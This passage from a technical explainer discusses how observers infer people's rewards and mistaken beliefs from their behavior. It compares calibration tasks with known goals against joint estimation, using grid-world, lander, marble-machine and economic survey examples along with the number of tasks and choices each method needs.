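| Underconfident | 86.7 | 88.5 | 74.7 | 88.0 |
| Noisy overconfident | 79.2 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 7.0 |
| Noisy underconfident | 91.2 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 86.7 |

Algorithm 1 had the best average, but it did not beat the better of the two fixed assumptions for any of the four people with false beliefs. Two of these differences are too small to mean much. But an observer would not know in advance which assumption was better, and assuming perfect choices worked very badly for the noisy overconfident person. Over these four people, Algorithm 1 averaged 84.8 per cent, compared with 80.2 for always assuming noisy choices. Joint training averaged 88.5 per cent without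 any known rewards.

Most of Algorithm 1's advantage came from people whose mistakes had nothing to do with dynamics. For the noisy versions of the two people who overvalued immediate rewards, it recovered 98.5 and 98.8 per cent, while no other method in the table got above 78. Without these two, joint training would have had a slightly higher average than Algorithm 1. These results are a good argument for learning the whole planner when the observer doesn't know what kind of mistake to expect. A method that fits only the dynamics would have had to attribute the overvaluing of immediate rewards to a false belief about where moves lead.

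### The cost of an approximate planner

A neural network only approximates planning, and Shah and colleagues measured how much reward is lost as a result. They replaced the network with soft value iteration, an exact calculation that uses the real transition probabilities. When the person planned perfectly, the exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9 per cent. They concluded that the loss from approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. They recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists already know.

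Some of the loss may arise because the network plans for only ten rounds. If each round passes values only between neighboring squares, ten rounds cannot carry a reward's value from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner.

The exact calculation also shows that false beliefs mattered little in this test. It recovered 97.5 per cent for the overconfident person and 98.9 per cent for the underconfident one, even though it assumed that both had correct beliefs. It recovered only 8.7 per cent for the noisy overconfident person, but it did equally badly for a noisy person with correct beliefs, so overconfidence did not cause the failure. Failures like these lowered its average over all twelve people to 71.9 per cent, well below Algorithm 1's.

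A person who misjudges the chance of slipping will usually still head for the best square. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer who can see where the person ends up needs to know little else to do well in these grids. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer generally needs the correct transition probabilities to guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies. It adds that slightly wrong probabilities will presumably give similar policies, and the results for the two people without noise fit this.

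Scrambled buttons are a much more serious error, because they can send a person to the wrong end of the grid. Shah and colleagues did not test anyone with this error or compare Algorithm 1 with a method that fits only the dynamics, so their results don't show which approach handles serious false beliefs better.

### Going straight from behavior to rewards

An observer who only wants to know the reward doesn't need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict rewards directly from behavior. For each training task, the network receives recordings of what someone did and a set of states with known rewards, and learns to predict those rewards from the recordings.

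On the grids designed by Shah and colleagues, this method recovered nearly all the possible reward and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every type of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues think it does better because it avoids learning an approximate planner and then working backwards through it. If so, the loss that discouraged Shah and colleagues came from their method rather than from their decision not to assume in advance what mistakes the person makes.

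The method can also use behavior that is not an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Robots trained to imitate the gestures got no closer to the goal.

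Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under some technical conditions, the predicted rewards approach the probability-weighted average of all the reward functions that could have produced the behavior. The proof requires the new recordings to come from the same distribution of goals and mistakes as the training data. Suppose the pilot from earlier sections has flown many cargoes of known value, and an observer has noted that the pilot coasts 73 per cent of the time when a crash is worth −8 and 50 per cent when it is worth −18. If the pilot then coasts 50 per cent of the time with an unknown cargo, the observer can infer that a crash is worth −18 without knowing what the pilot believes about crashes, as long as those beliefs haven't changed.

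Now suppose the value of a quick landing rises from 2 to 3, and the pilot coasts half the time with another unknown cargo. The old notes still give −18 for the value of a crash, c. An observer who has fitted the pilot's belief, a crash probability of 0.1, solves 3(0.9) + 0.1c = 0 and gets −27. The observer can reuse the fitted belief under the new conditions, but would need new calibration flights to update the notes.

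Learning without a model of the person also takes a lot of data. In the grid test, the network had about 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues used demonstrations of a pick-and-place task in which the hand circled the wrong position. The trained robot closed 78 per cent of the distance to the goal when the network had learned from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each, but only 2 per cent with 80 tasks and 100 states each. All the demonstrators in these experiments were programs. A user won't perform a thousand calibration tasks for an assistive robot, so the training data would have to come from many people, and a new user would have to make the same kinds of mistakes as those people.

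### One unknown too many

Without known goals, the observer must estimate the rewards and the beliefs together. In the pilot example, suppose the observer knows the values of a quick and a slow landing, but each cargo has its own unknown crash value. Each cargo then adds one equation and one unknown. The believed crash probability is another unknown, shared by all the cargoes, so ten cargoes give ten equations in eleven unknowns. Adding more cargoes always leaves one equation too few, unless the observer knows the crash value of one of them.

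Changing the craft instead of the cargo has the same problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards, up to a constant. This works if the observer knows what the person believes about each environment. Otherwise, each new craft adds another unknown belief.

Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every state. If they also know the person's beliefs and discount factor, they can work out all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about that one action gives wrong rewards, even though the model still fits the behavior perfectly. Joint estimation carries the same risk because it always needs some assumption in place of the known goal, and a good fit does not show that the assumption is true.

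### Assuming that the person is close to optimal

Shah and colleagues call the joint training in the table Algorithm 2. It assumes that people plan reasonably well. A network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner on 7,000 random grids. The observer then uses this network to infer rewards from the real person's behavior. Finally, training adjusts the network and the rewards together, so that the network can pick up the person's biases.

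The method fails without its first two steps. Training the planner and the rewards jointly from a random start recovered 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. When the researchers trained them in turns instead, also from a random start, plans based on the inferred rewards collected −3.9 per cent on average.

Yet joint training from a random start predicted the simulated people's moves best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for Algorithm 2, and it also did best for every other simulated person. An observer who chose a method by how well it predicted behavior would therefore have chosen one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result implies that this can happen.

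The fitting criterion does not rule out reversing the signs of the planner and the rewards together. Starting from a perfect planner makes high reward values stand for what the person wants, and later training seems to preserve this, though the starting point does not guarantee it. Since worse rewards can come with better predictions, longer training could conceivably move the network away from the correct rewards.

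Algorithm 2's success with the overconfident and underconfident people is the best evidence for doing without known rewards. But as Shah and colleagues point out, only Algorithm 2 started from a perfect planner, which gave it information that Algorithm 1 lacked. They do not report the obvious next test, which is to start Algorithm 1 the same way and then train it on the known rewards. Their simulated people also suited the assumption of near-optimal planning, since most of them planned well enough to reach a good square. A user with scrambled buttons is far from optimal, and on Reddy and colleagues' grid, where users had that problem, joint estimation did much worse than fitting the dynamics first.

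### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward function R, the person's internal dynamics model T and the real dynamics P as three separate unknowns. Their method adjusts all three to make the whole recording as probable as possible:

maximize Σ [log π(a | s; R, T) + log P(s′ | s, a)]

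The first term is about the person's choices and the second about what happened next. T appears only in the first term, so the choices alone have to determine both R and T.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the person knows the real dynamics, so T and P are the same and both terms help to estimate the same numbers. They tested the method on a map made from a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent of the time in forest. If a traveler keeps walking around the forest, the observer can infer that the forest is hard to cross, even without a recording of anyone trying.

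With few demonstrations, Herman and colleagues' method estimated the dynamics more accurately than one that used only the recorded outcomes. Its estimates also predicted behavior better on a second map. The method is useful when an observer who knows little about an environment watches someone who knows it well. It doesn't help when the person being watched is wrong about the dynamics, and a reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper noted that Herman and colleagues had concentrated on finding the true dynamics.

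Herman and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of two known features: the brightness of the map, which favored roads, and whether the traveler had reached the goal. Restricting the reward in this way can sometimes supply the missing equation. Suppose the observer assumes that a crash is twice as bad with a cargo that weighs twice as much. The pilot coasts 73 per cent of the time with the light cargo and 55 per cent with the heavy one, so coasting is worth 1.0 more than burning in the first case and 0.2 more in the second. If k is the cost of a crash with the light cargo, then

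2(1 − p) − pk = 1.0

2(1 − p) − 2pk = 0.2

The solution is p = 0.1 and k = 8, so the observer has recovered both the false belief and the reward without a calibration task.

But this depends heavily on the assumption about weight. If the pilot's true crash values are −8 and −12, coasting with the heavy cargo is worth 0.6 more than burning, so they will coast about 65 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that a crash is twice as bad with the heavy cargo then gets p = 0.3 and k = 1.3. This model fits both coasting rates exactly, even though the estimated belief is three times too high and the crash seems only a sixth as bad as it is to the pilot.

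### Assuming that beliefs are fairly accurate

A less rigid approach is to say how accurate the person's beliefs are likely to be. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a single number, λ:

maximize the average of [log π(a | s; R, T) + λ log T(s′ | s, a)]

The second term now contains T instead of P, so it favors beliefs that would have predicted what happened. When λ is very large, the person's beliefs must closely match the recorded outcomes, much as economists assume under rational expectations. When λ is zero, T can be anything that helps explain the choices.

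If the reward is completely free, even a tiny λ determines the estimated belief. Suppose the pilot coasts 73 per cent of the time and crashes 80 per cent of those times. Every believed crash probability explains the choices equally well, given a suitable value for a crash, so the first term cannot distinguish between them. The second term is largest when the believed probability is 0.8, so the observer concludes that the pilot knows the danger and values a crash at 0.75, even if the pilot really believes the probability is 0.1 and dreads crashing. The size of λ matters only when other assumptions restrict the reward enough for the choices to be evidence about the beliefs.

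Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on a five-by-five grid, where an expert with correct beliefs walked from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the inferred reward as the probability that each square was the target, so the true value for the target corner was 1. The inferred value for that corner was 0.43 when λ was 0.5 and 0.41 when λ was 10. When λ was 0.001, it was only 0.21, and squares far from the corner were also inferred to be likely targets.

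With the smallest λ, the fitted dynamics also included diagonal moves, which were impossible on this grid and tended to point towards the goal. The fit can make an expert's action look sensible either by raising the reward or by changing the dynamics so that the action leads somewhere better, and it did some of both. It therefore attributed to the expert an optimistic false belief that the expert did not have. For an observer looking for false beliefs, this is worse than missing one, because the error looks like a real finding.

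A high λ has the opposite fault, since it would remove from the estimate a false belief that the person holds. The right setting depends on how accurate the person's beliefs are, which a calibration task measures. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of λ for biased human demonstrators to future work.

Their main aim was instead to train simulated robots to move well from only ten expert demonstrations. Their two algorithms beat the existing ones in six of nine tests. With a strong prior, the method assumes bad outcomes wherever the recordings contain no data, to discourage the robot from going there. The fitted dynamics in those places therefore do not describe what the expert expected.

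### When calibration is impractical or aims change

The best argument for joint estimation is that calibration is often impossible. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Nobody could have asked all those travelers to make test trips first. Even when calibration is possible, it can tire the person out.

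Observers could instead ask people to choose between two short stretches of behavior, which takes less effort than giving a demonstration. But false beliefs affect these choices too. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that rewards inferred from them can mix up a person's goals with their beliefs, even with unlimited data. In its example, the inferred reward is high for moving left from the leftmost square, although that move actually leaves the person in place and loses reward.

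For old recordings, joint estimation may be the only option, and the observer should try several substitute assumptions to see how much the inferred beliefs change. If the person is available, even one task with a known goal may be more informative than many without. In the pilot example, if crash values are unrestricted, the observer can learn nothing about the believed crash probability from flights with unknown cargoes, however many there are.

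A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper gave a different reason to estimate rewards and beliefs together. The reviewer argued that people who badly misunderstand how the world works will usually adjust their rewards to fit what they believe. For example, someone who thinks a soft landing is impossible may stop trying for one.

Much of this adjustment needs no change in the reward function. Suppose the pilot values a crash at −8 and comes to believe that coasting leads to one 90 per cent of the time. Coasting is then worth 2(0.1) − 8(0.9) = −7, so the pilot will almost always burn. A quick landing is still worth 2 to them, though their behaviour may suggest that they no longer care about it. The soft Bellman equation already accounts for the effect of the pilot's belief on their choices.

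Sometimes the aim does change. A lander player may decide that the flags are out of reach and try only to avoid crashing. The known reward is then wrong, and fitting the dynamics will attribute the player's behavior to a false belief about the craft. Joint estimation allows for a different aim in principle, but the landings alone don't favor that explanation over a false belief. Asking the player what they were trying to do would provide evidence for choosing between the two.

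## How many calibration tasks are needed

An observer can learn more from one task with a known goal than from any number of tasks with unknown goals, but one task still barely narrows down what the person believes about how their actions work. Reddy and colleagues point out that if someone on the seven-by-seven grid always heads for the same target, a model in which every action leads straight there can explain whatever they do.

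Taken literally, this model makes all four commands equally good, so the choice rule would predict random presses. A small change fixes this. Suppose that on some square the person presses "left" 70 per cent of the time and each of the other commands 10 per cent. Let reaching the target be worth 10 and ending up anywhere else 0, with β at 1. The model then reproduces these percentages exactly if the probability of going straight to the target is about 0.19 higher for "left" than for each other command, but it contains no information about which way the person thinks "left" goes.

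A second target makes this trick harder but still possible. If the person presses "left" for one target and "up" for the other, each command can lead to its own target in the model. The trick works less well when the person presses "left" for several targets, because one press can't lead to all of them for certain. The number of tasks needed to rule out such models depends on how many outcomes the person might expect, and it can be calculated exactly for a single choice.

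### Counting tasks for a single choice

Imagine a machine with two buttons, A and B, that drops a marble into a left, middle or right cup. The observer knows how many points each cup is worth and wants to know how likely the person thinks each cup is after each button. The round ends when the marble lands, so the value of a button is simply the average number of points the person expects from it. The choice rule then gives

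log [π(A) / π(B)] = β Σₒ [T(o | A) − T(o | B)] R(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A over B. It is 0 when the person picks both equally often and about 1.1 when they pick A three times as often.

This equation includes the person's beliefs only as differences between the buttons in the probability of each outcome. Each button's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences add up to 0, and with N outcomes only N − 1 of them are free. Each task gives one equation, so the observer needs N − 1 tasks with independent rewards, meaning that no task's rewards can be a combination of the other tasks' rewards, even after adding the same number of points to every cup.

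With three cups, two tasks are enough. Suppose β is 1 and the person believes that A sends the marble left, middle or right with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and B with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). In the first task, the left cup is worth 2 points and the others nothing. The log-odds of picking A are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the person picks A 69 per cent of the time. In the second task, the middle cup is worth 2 points instead, and the person picks each button half the time. The observer divides the log-odds in each task by 2 to get the believed probability under A minus that under B, which is 0.4 for the left cup and 0 for the middle one. The difference for the right cup must then be −0.4, because the three differences sum to 0.

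The observer would have learned nothing from a poorly chosen second task. For example, if the middle and right cups had each been worth 2 points, the log-odds would have been −0.8, which the observer could have predicted from the first task. A third task, with 2 points for the right cup only, also adds no equation, but it is a useful check because the person should pick A 31 per cent of the time. If they don't, either their beliefs changed between tasks or the observer is wrong about the goal or the choice rule.

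The same two tasks would be enough for a machine with ten buttons, because the observer can compare every button with A in each task. But no number of tasks would reveal the probabilities themselves, only the differences between buttons. Someone who believes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) for B has the same differences and will make the same choices whatever the cups are worth. From these differences, the observer can conclude only that the person gives A at least a 0.4 chance of sending the marble left.

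The observer can work out the full beliefs from the differences in two cases. The first is when the observer already knows what the person believes about one button. This made the pilot in earlier sections an easy case, since burning the engine was certain to lead to a slow landing and only the effect of coasting was in doubt. The second is when the person is very sure what each button does. Someone who thinks that A always sends the marble left and B always sends it right has differences of (1, 0, −1), and no other pair of beliefs produces those.

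The differences are enough to infer what the cups are worth to someone from their choices, because the probabilities themselves cancel out of those choices too. Shared autonomy software also needs the missing probabilities, because it should deliver what the person expected. Suppose the person presses A, and the software could make the marble fall with probabilities of either (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The software can't determine from the calibration tasks which of the two the person expected.

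### Noisy choices and weak beliefs

Everything above assumes that the observer knows the person's choice consistency, β. In the equation, β appears only multiplied by the differences in belief, so a β of 1 with a difference of 0.4 gives the same log-odds as a β of 2 with a difference of 0.2. A person who chooses noisily therefore looks just like one who chooses consistently but thinks the choice of button matters less. Raising the rewards doesn't help tell them apart, since it multiplies both people's log-odds by the same factor.

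An observer who makes the wrong assumption about certainty can mistake an unsure person for a careless one. Suppose the observer assumes, as Reddy and colleagues do for continuous tasks, that the person expects exactly one outcome from each action, but lets β vary. The best fit to the marble choices is then a person who is sure that A goes left and B goes right and has a β of 0.4. This fit is perfect in both tasks. With β fixed at 1, as Reddy and colleagues have it, the same belief would predict that the person picks A 88 per cent of the time in the first task instead of 69 per cent.

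The obvious remedy is to measure β in a separate calibration task where the person can't be wrong about what the actions do. For example, if one button is labelled as giving 1 point and the other as giving none, and the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, β is 1. But people probably make fewer slips with labelled buttons than when steering a falling spacecraft, so a β measured with the buttons may be too high for the spacecraft.

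As with the missing probabilities, the confusion does less harm when the observer only wants to infer rewards. In single choices, behavior depends only on the product of β and the differences, which the calibration tasks do determine. But software that tries to work out where the person expected to go needs to estimate β and the differences separately.

Some noise is useful, however. A person who always picked the better button would pick A every time in the first marble task, whether the difference in belief was 0.4 or 0.04. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) has this problem when estimating people's beliefs from their choices between two cages. A whole range of beliefs fits the choices of someone who reasons perfectly and chooses without noise. With some noise, the observer can in theory work out both the beliefs and the amount of noise, because the model describes each person with only four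 numbers. When the noise is large, though, people with quite different beliefs become hard to tell apart in practice.

### How many choices per task

So far the observer has known the exact percentages, which would take unlimited data. With n independent choices, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of picking A. For the first marble task, p is 0.69. Five choices give a standard error of about 0.97, which is larger than the log-odds of 0.8 that the observer is trying to measure. With 45 choices it falls to 0.32, so the usual 95 per cent interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, and the believed difference could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7. Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 470 choices.

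These numbers look discouraging, but the observer can reduce them by choosing the stakes well. The belief is the log-odds divided by the reward, so a larger reward also divides the error by more. Against this, a larger reward makes the person choose A so regularly that each choice carries little information. With the same beliefs and β still at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Points for the left cup | How often the person picks A | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 in the believed difference |
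|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 117 |
| 6 | 92% | 36 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 746 |

A reward of 6 is about the best possible here. At 20 points, the formula's estimate of 746 rounds is, if anything, too low, because the person would most likely never press B in that many rounds, and the observer could conclude only that the difference was large. In general, a task measures a belief most efficiently when the person gets it right about nine times in ten. The observer can't know the right stakes before measuring the belief, but a few trial rounds would show whether the task is far too easy or too hard.

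More choices on one task don't make up for a missing task. If the observer uses all 90 choices on the left cup, the standard error of that log-odds is 0.23, but the observer learns nothing about the middle cup. Splitting the choices equally gives estimates of both log-odds, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.30.

### When people plan ahead

In most tasks of interest, an action leads to a place from which the person acts again, so the value of that place replaces the points in the cup. This value depends on the person's beliefs about all the later actions, so the equations are no longer linear and may have several solutions. The observer also can't choose independent tasks directly. For example, two neighboring targets in the far corner of a grid have different rewards, but from the opposite corner the same moves look good for both. So N − 1 is only a guide to the number of tasks needed for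 longer plans.

Economists have proved something close to a theorem for a related problem. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, study people whose rewards and beliefs are both unknown, but who make the same kind of decision every year until some final year. In their model, the log-odds of choosing action a over action b in year t are

R(s, a) − R(s, b) + γ Σₛ′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)] Vₜ₊₁(s′)

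with β set to 1. This is the marble equation with two additions, the immediate rewards and the values of next year's states. As the final year approaches, there is less time left to benefit from being in a good state, so the values change while the rewards and beliefs stay the same. Subtracting one year's equation from the next removes the unknown rewards. Each year then does the work of a new calibration task, although nobody designed it as one.

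How many years the observer needs depends on J, the number of states, and on what else the observer knows. An and colleagues show that 2J consecutive years are enough if the observer knows the person's beliefs about one action in one state, and that J + 1 are enough if the observer knows the beliefs about that action in every state. Seeing the final year also helps, because nothing comes after it and the choices made then reveal the rewards directly. An observer who sees the final year and knows the beliefs about one action in every state needs only J − 1 earlier years to get enough equations, the same number as in the count for the marble machine.

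The result also shows that planning can make beliefs easier to recover. With the marble machine, the observer needed to know the probabilities for at least one button. With a separate machine in every room, they would need to know the probabilities for one button in each room. But a person who plans a route through several rooms compares the rooms as well as the buttons, so their choices reveal what they expect in one room relative to another. This is why, in An and colleagues' result, knowing the probabilities for a single action in a single state can be enough.

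Calibration tasks can't reveal a shift in beliefs that applies equally to every action in every state. Suppose two people have the same beliefs, except that one thinks every action in every state is 0.05 more likely to lead to state 1 and 0.05 less likely to lead to state 2. If rewards depend only on the state reached, the values they assign to states differ by the same amount in every state, so they make identical choices on every task. This problem doesn't arise on a grid for anyone who correctly believes that a single move can't reach most squares. The shift would have to lower the probability of reaching some square from everywhere on the grid, which is impossible where that probability is already zero.

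### From a proof to an estimate

An and colleagues' own simulations show that a proof of this kind does not guarantee accurate estimates. In one of them, 15,000 choices were not enough to estimate the beliefs well. They simulated 2,500 people with three states and six years of choices each. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of one believed probability had a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The estimates of the rewards were much better, with standard deviations of 0.11 or less. An and colleagues describe the method as performing well and note that it estimates rewards more accurately than beliefs.

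This matters for their main application, which uses an American survey of 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 to infer what households believe about their future income. The states are low, medium and high income, and the action is whether the wife works. According to the fitted model, medium-income households with a working wife expect to stay in the medium band with a probability of 55.6 per cent, but 92.1 per cent of them did. More than half of the women had over 15 years of data, so the estimates may be more precise than those in the simulation. But they depend on the assumptions that high-income households with a working wife predict their income correctly, and that the appeal of working does not change over two decades. If women come to enjoy work less as they approach 60, the method will attribute some of that change to false beliefs about income.

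Known rewards remove that risk and many of the unknowns, and they make a deadline unnecessary. When a decision looks the same every year and has no final year, later years add no new equations. An and colleagues then need a second variable, such as an interest rate, that affects the reward in a simple way and that people predict correctly. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a similar requirement in research on competing firms. A study of how McDonald's and Burger King opened stores in the United Kingdom found that Burger King had biased beliefs, but the method must start from reliable estimates of a firm's beliefs at two values of some variable. An experimenter who sets calibration tasks can create the necessary variation by moving the target or changing the points.

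*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) returns to choices without planning. It presents its results as a complement to those of An and colleagues, and focuses on how much the conclusions depend on the modelling assumptions. The grid experiments by Reddy and colleagues show how strong that dependence can be.

### One to forty-nine tasks on a grid

Reddy and colleagues varied the number of calibration tasks from 1 to 49, using each square of their seven-by-seven grid as a possible target. Some simulated users had mixed up the four commands in the same way on every square, while others had mixed them up differently in different parts of the grid, so that "left" might take them down in the top half and right in the bottom half. The researchers fitted beliefs with and without the action intent prior, which assumes that the person expects only outcomes that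 some command could produce. They checked how well the fitted model predicted the next square that the user expected, and how often the user reached the target with the software's help.

The fitted beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. They were much more accurate for users whose confusion was the same everywhere. The prior helped mainly with that kind of confusion.

Counting the unknowns shows how much the assumptions matter. If any command can lead to any square, there are 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free probabilities, while one task reveals at most the 147 numbers that make up a policy. The table below gives the ratio of free probabilities to policy numbers under three sets of assumptions, ignoring moves off the grid.

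| What the observer assumes | Free probabilities | Fewest tasks that could match them |
|---|---|---|
| Any square can follow any command | 9,408 | 64 |
| Each command means some mixture of the four real moves, which may differ between squares | 588 | 4 |
| The mixture is the same on every square | 12 | 1 |

By this count, even all 49 tasks should not be enough for the unrestricted model. Yet Reddy and colleagues report that it could recover the users' beliefs accurately, probably because the simulated users expected one certain outcome from each command. As with the person who is sure where each marble will go, few other beliefs fit when the probabilities are exactly 0 and 1. The researchers did not test the harder case of a user who thought, for example, that "left" worked four times in five.

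The bottom row of the table describes a model they did not fit. Their tables of beliefs had a separate entry for every square, with or without the prior, so data about "left" on one square couldn't help the procedure interpret "left" on another. Even so, a confusion that was the same everywhere was easier to learn than one that varied by place. Perhaps users whose confusion varied spent more time going back and forth between a few squares, which left little data for the rest of the grid. An observer who had reason to think that people mix up buttons the same way everywhere could include that assumption in the model and might need only one or two tasks.

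The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. Reddy and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations for every task, so going from 1 task to 49 raised the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 49,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra data, but probably only a small part, since 1,000 walks across a grid of 49 squares already give a fairly precise picture of what someone does on one task. The experiment did not test 49 tasks with 20 demonstrations each, which is closer to what a patient volunteer could manage.

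In studies of people and monkeys, researchers have coped with scarce data by allowing very few possible beliefs or a very simple form of belief. The lander study had nine tasks with five demonstrations each, and it used seven parameters instead of thousands of probabilities. Golub and colleagues could refit their monkey's model to windows of 48 trials because they assumed it was linear. By contrast, the network that Shah and colleagues trained to imitate a whole planner needed 7,000 complete policies.

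When there are only seven parameters, a single landing site might be enough to determine them. The other sites could then be used, like the third marble task, to check whether one set of beliefs explains everything the person does. Reddy and colleagues instead fitted all nine sites together.

### Choosing tasks that tell the observer more

If a person will do only ten tasks, the observer should choose informative ones. A standard way to compare tasks is to calculate how much each is expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty. This reduction is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

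Suppose the observer of the marble machine has narrowed the person's beliefs to two equally likely candidates. One is the belief from before, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for A and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for B. The other is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for A and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for B. The observer can set the points for each cup, with a gap of 6 between the best and worst cups.

| Points for left, middle and right | Picks A under the original belief | Picks A under the other belief | Expected information from one choice |
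|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 92% | 92% | 0 bits |
| 0, 6, 0 | 50% | 8% | 0.16 bits |
| 0, 3, −3 | 77% | 23% | 0.22 bits |

The most informative task makes people with different beliefs want different buttons. Rewarding the left cup is useless here because both candidates agree about that cup, although it was the best way to measure how much more likely A was to send the marble left.

In a game with many steps, it is much harder to see by inspection which rewards will do this. *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior* (2019) gives an example with only six states. Rewards that looked sensible to a human designer led different types of player to behave in much the same way. Rewards chosen by an optimization procedure made the types much easier to tell apart.

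Rafferty, Zaharia and Griffiths (2014), in *Optimally designing games for behavioural research*, use expected information to choose between versions of a game before anyone plays. For each version, they calculate how players with each candidate belief would act, given the game's rules and rewards, and how much those actions would narrow down the candidates. The best versions needed half as many players as an uninformed choice to reach the same precision. *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design* adds that the predicted information correlated with the information gained from real players' actions. This check matters because the predictions depend on a model of how people play. The game was about learning a concept, so it provides only indirect evidence for beliefs about the effects of actions.

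Halving the number of players helps, but it doesn't make thousands of unknown probabilities manageable to estimate. The calculation also takes the list of candidate beliefs as given. In the marble example, the task with 0, 3 and −3 points is the best one for deciding between two particular beliefs, but if the truth is a third belief, the result may clearly favor one of the two even though both are wrong. It would be sensible to use widely varying rewards in some of the tasks, whatever the current candidates are, and to use the rest to separate the candidates that survive. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of search for tasks with more complicated models of behavior, and includes testing those models' auxiliary assumptions among the search's aims.

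Nobody seems to have applied these methods to the lander, whose nine tasks were very similar. A better set might reward landing quickly in some rounds and saving fuel in others, because someone who underestimates gravity would then make different mistakes from someone who overestimates the engine's power. But these rewards are further from what players expect of a landing game, so the observer can be less sure that players will adopt them.

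## Whether people pursue the given goal, and whether false beliefs cause their errors

An observer can tell lander players to save fuel, but some will still just try to land. If the observer fits their beliefs by assuming they were trying to save fuel, he will attribute every wasteful burn to a false belief about the engine. A player who wants to save fuel and understands the engine, but is slow at the controls, will also waste fuel. The fitted belief is wrong in both cases, and the observer can't detect the error from the recordings alone.

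### Paying people to adopt a goal

Economists who study markets in a laboratory have to give participants goals, and they usually do it with money. If the experimenter promises to buy back a worthless token for $5, a participant has a reason to pay up to $5 for it. Economists call this inducing a value. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, presented a theory of induced value, based on the premise that the decisions of "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory can help develop and test theories of the whole economy.

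A payment motivates people to pursue the given goal only if they want more money, the amount depends on what they do, and they know what earns it. They also have to care about the money more than about anything else the task affects, such as effort, boredom or looking clever. A flat fee for playing the lander game gives players no reason to save fuel. A cent for every litre saved gives them a reason, but the fun of a fast landing may be a stronger one.

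Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that experiments test a theory together with assumptions of this kind, such as that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions are clear. A prediction may therefore fail because the payments were inadequate, even if the theory is true. Calibration is more exposed to this problem than an ordinary experiment, because inadequate payments can change the estimated belief without making any prediction fail.

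### Teaching people a reward function

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) wanted to infer rewards from people's choices between pairs of short recordings. To check the results against a known reward function, they taught the same one to all the participants.

Participants drove a delivery van around a small town on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 in gas, or $2 on brick, while each coin added $1 and each roadblock took away $1. Participants were instructed to maximize the van's profit, and the instructions alternated with practice drives that each taught one or two rules. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of recordings and answered seven questions about the game.

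Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online, all of whom had completed at least 100 jobs with an approval rating of 99 per cent or more. They removed 58 for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on the questions. They then removed 35 of the remaining 85 for preferring, at least once, a recording in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people, 35 per cent of those who started.

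These figures probably exaggerate how hard it is to teach a goal. Everyone received $5 regardless of their answers, so the profits in the game were imaginary, and one careless answer could be enough to fail the sheep test. Still, questions with right answers are a better check than asking people whether they understood. The lander players were confident that they understood their task, but we don't know how many would have passed a test.

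A calibration study would need different questions, however. Only one of the seven was about the goal, so someone who thought the goal was to collect coins could still score 6 and stay in the sample. Others were about what happens when the van runs into a house or a sheep. Wrong answers to those can reveal false beliefs about how actions work, which calibration is supposed to measure, so excluding people for them would remove the people of most interest.

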